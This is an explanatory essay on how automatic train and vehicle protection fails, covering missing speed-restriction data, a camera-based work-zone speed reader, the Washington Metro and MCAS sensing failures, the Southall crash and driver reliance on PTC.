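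The equipment on the train could not detect this breach because it compared the train's speed with a limit that didn't include the restriction. A driver discovered the error and, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018), told the signaller that the speed on the cab display didn't account for the temporary restrictions. The signallers had no sign that anything was wrong, according to Modern Railways.

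In this case a person corrected the machine, but the restrictions were long-standing, so a driver who knew the line could remember them. If a repair crew had asked for a new restriction the night before, a driver who relied on the screen would have had nothing to check it against. Printed notices and trackside boards are therefore still useful on a line with automatic enforcement, provided that staff don't produce them from the same faulty list.

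Hooey and colleagues heard about similar mismatches from American crews. Eight of the 40 said that the restrictions in PTC had not matched their paperwork during the incident they reported. Some restrictions were missing from PTC, and others were "phantom" limits that weren't in the paperwork. Thirty said that in the previous three months PTC had failed at least once to apply a known restriction or to recognise a crossing or work zone. Some versions of PTC don't let crews see the restrictions in advance, and the researchers suggested changing this so that crews could check them against their paperwork before leaving.

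### Temporary limits on roads

A car's map may not include a temporary speed limit, because work-zone limits are posted on portable signs and message boards and rarely get into digital maps. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* cites 899 deaths in American construction zones in 2023 and reports that speeding plays a part in about a third of fatal work-zone crashes.

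The researchers built a system that reads these limits with a camera and a small computer in the car. It works in four steps:

1. An object detector looks for cones, signs, workers and construction vehicles.
2. If it finds enough of them, a second model judges whether the whole scene looks like an active construction site.
3. The system combines these results over time, and it needs stronger evidence to decide that a work zone has begun than to decide that it is continuing.
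4. It reads speed limits from signs and message boards. For an ordinary sign, it has to follow the sign for at least 15 video frames and get the same number in at least 80 per cent of them.

| Task | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a work zone | 490 video sequences | Found 96.5% of work zones, but 31% of its detections were false |
| Read ordinary speed limit signs | 39 signs in 35 minutes of driving | Read 21, missed 18 and made one false detection |
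| Read electronic message boards | 7 boards | Read the 3 that the camera captured clearly, but not reliably the other 4 |

The system never misread the number on a sign, but it missed nearly half of the signs, mostly in poor visibility such as rain at night or heavy fog. Repeated signs helped, and in nine of the ten drives it read at least one sign by the first or second time a limit appeared. The sample is very small, so even if each sign were an independent test, the true share of signs read could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent.

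These results are good enough for warning a driver but not for automatic enforcement. The system's estimate of when the car entered a work zone was wrong by 4.7 seconds on average, or about 105 metres at 50 mph. When the system reads no limit, it outputs none, so a car that relied on it would keep its previous speed. An engineer could instead make the car slow down whenever the system detects a work zone, but nearly a third of those slowdowns would be unnecessary. A reasonable compromise would be to alert the driver when the system finds a work zone but no limit.

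A car can also read a speed limit sign correctly and then use a different number. In Belgium, Tesla's system sometimes displayed 50 km/h after recognising a 30 km/h sign.

### False sensing: the Washington Metro and MCAS

A machine can follow the right rule and still act on false information about its surroundings. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train.

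The Metro detected trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends an electrical signal along a section of rail to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied if the receiver gets nothing. This design is normally safe because a broken wire also makes the track appear occupied. At Fort Totten, however, a fault let a signal reach the receiver by another path, so the system treated the track under the stopped train as empty and commanded the next train to travel at 55 mph. The driver used the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but it was too late to stop.

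Technicians had replaced part of the circuit five days earlier, and it had failed to detect trains ever since, but those trains had kept moving and cleared the section before anything hit them. After a near-collision in 2005, the Metro had developed a test that would have exposed the fault, but it had not made sure that technicians used it. The control centre's computer also raised so many false alarms about track circuits that staff no longer treated them as urgent.

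On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor. It was designed to push the aircraft's nose down, without waiting for the pilot, when the angle between the wings and the airflow became too steep. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157.

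Pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used. Another crew had done this on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual, and had assumed that pilots would counter a malfunction within a few seconds. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to correct the tail stabilizer by hand.

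After the first crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the uncorrected fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It reminded pilots of the override procedure and let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Boeing's revised MCAS software compares two angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always pull up harder than it pushes down. A second source is a good defence against false sensing, but the right response when sources disagree depends on the machine. An aircraft can fly without MCAS for the rest of the journey, while a railway that can't tell whether the track is occupied should stop the next train.

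### Protection switched off: Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997, the driver of an express from Swansea to London passed two caution signals without slowing down. The express then passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people.

The express's AWS should have sounded a horn at both caution signals, but staff had isolated it after it developed a fault. Automatic Train Protection, which British Rail had been testing on this route, would probably have stopped the train, but it was also switched off. The rules still allowed the express to run at up to 125 mph. The cab at the other end of the train had a working AWS, so staff could probably have restored the warnings by turning the train round.

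The railway had treated the Automatic Warning System as an aid to the driver and Automatic Train Protection as an experiment, so each seemed optional. With neither in use, nothing checked the driver's attention between the first caution signal and the collision. British railways later tightened the rules for trains whose protection isn't working.

TPWS, which Britain installed after this accident, also has gaps. The standard version can stop a train in time only from speeds of up to about 75 mph, and in 2001 about a third of the network allowed higher speeds. It also depends on stronger braking than some trains could manage, including the type of express in the Southall crash. At about 400 high-risk signals, engineers added another speed trap that raises that speed to 100 mph. Neither version can guarantee that an express doing 125 mph will stop in time.

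Some trains approached the buffers at the end of the line so slowly that the speed trap's timer ran out and restarted between the two transmitters, and the equipment then braked them as if they were speeding. Railways told drivers to pass the traps at 5 mph until engineers could fit shorter ones. At that speed, a train might have to accelerate again just before the buffers, which arguably made a collision more likely than it had been without TPWS.

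Under American rules, a train may generally continue at reduced speed if PTC fails during a journey, but it usually can't depart if PTC fails to start up beforehand, so a wide outage can strand passengers. In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed letting trains run for 24 hours during such an outage, under the same speed limits as after a failure en route. After that they would have to slow down further, to restricted speed. The time limit is a good idea because it gives the railroad a strong reason to repair the system. Sound Transit had no such pressure when PTC fell behind schedule before the DuPont derailment.

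### Do protected drivers stop checking?

When Hooey and colleagues asked 40 drivers and conductors whether they tended to rely on PTC for handling their trains, 37 said no. But two of the 40 had relied on PTC to alert them to a temporary restriction, and received no alert because the railroad had planned a PTC outage on that stretch. Their written bulletins had listed the outage, and the crew had discussed it in a safety briefing. People's descriptions of their general habits are therefore weak evidence of what they will do on a particular day.

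Going back to running without PTC can also cause mistakes. On some lines, the maximum speed is lower when PTC is off, and crews have to remember it or look it up. Hooey and colleagues report that analysts for the NASA scheme had recently seen more cases of drivers forgetting the change. Yet 34 of the 40 people interviewed said they needed no time to readjust after a failure. They may be right about handling the train, but a driver who has forgotten the lower limit won't feel any need to adjust.

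The interviews also suggest that protection doesn't always make people careless. Twenty-six people said that PTC had changed how they drove, and 23 of them had become more cautious, for example by braking earlier to avoid an automatic stop. More people complained of distraction than of complacency. Thirty said PTC had distracted them in the previous three months, often with its audible alerts, and 26 said it had increased their workload. *Positive Train Control Study* can't show how common these effects are, because all 40 people had chosen to report a problem and 35 used the same family of PTC systems.

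A cab display can also draw a driver's eyes away from the track. After a 2011 incident at an automatic level crossing at Llanbadarn, on the Cambrian lines, RAIB (2012) made a recommendation about how drivers use the cab's information screens.

Enforcement can still improve safety when drivers depend on it heavily, as long as the equipment is nearly always on. Suppose that drivers without enforcement miss one restriction in 100,000, and that drivers who depend on it miss ten times as many. If enforcement fails in one of every 200 cases where it has to act, the driver and the equipment will both miss only one restriction in 2 million.

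| Situation | Restrictions that both driver and machine miss |
|---|---|
| No enforcement, driver not dependent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Enforcement always on, driver not dependent | 1 in 20 million |
| Enforcement always on, dependent driver | 1 in 2 million |
| Enforcement off 1% of the time, dependent driver | 1 in 670,000 |
| Enforcement off 10% of the time, dependent driver | 1 in 96,000 |
| A journey with enforcement off, dependent driver | 1 in 10,000 |

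In this example, enforcement would have to be off for nearly a tenth of the time before dependence made the railway as a whole less safe. But the last row shows that crew members whose PTC has just failed are ten times more likely to miss a restriction than if they had never had PTC. It therefore makes sense to lower their speed and have the dispatcher remind them of each restriction ahead.

### How many vehicles one error affects

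A data error can affect every vehicle until somebody finds it, whereas a driver who forgets a curve takes only one train through it too fast, and the next driver will almost certainly remember it.

| Failure | Vehicles at risk | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's lapse (DuPont) | One train | The train derailed |
| Missing limit (Cambrian line) | Every train, until staff restore the data | A driver remembered the restrictions |
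| False detection (Washington Metro) | Any train that stopped on the faulty circuit | Two trains collided after five days |
| Design that relies on one sensor (MCAS) | Any aircraft of that type whose sensor failed | Two aircraft crashed |
| Protection switched off (Southall) | One train, until staff repair it | Staff already knew |

The Southall failure should have been the easiest to prevent, because staff only had to change how a train ran when it had no protection, which required no new discovery.

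The harm from a data error depends mostly on how quickly someone notices it. Suppose a railway imposes 1,000 temporary restrictions a year and 200 trains pass each one. If drivers without enforcement miss a restriction once in every 10,000 passes, they will break about 20 restrictions a year, at different times and places. Suppose instead that enforcement works perfectly except that one restriction never reaches the trains, and that drivers rely on it completely. There will be four breaches if someone notices after four trains, but if nobody notices, all 200 trains will pass the same repair crew in breach of the restriction.

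A data error is also easier to correct than a human lapse, because once staff find it, a single change protects every later train. Railways could find such errors sooner by having each train send back the restrictions it received and automatically comparing them with the dispatcher's list. That would catch a restriction lost on the way to the train, but not one that the dispatcher forgot to enter. To catch those omissions, the first driver past each new restriction could slow down for the trackside board and report whether the cab screen shows the same limit.
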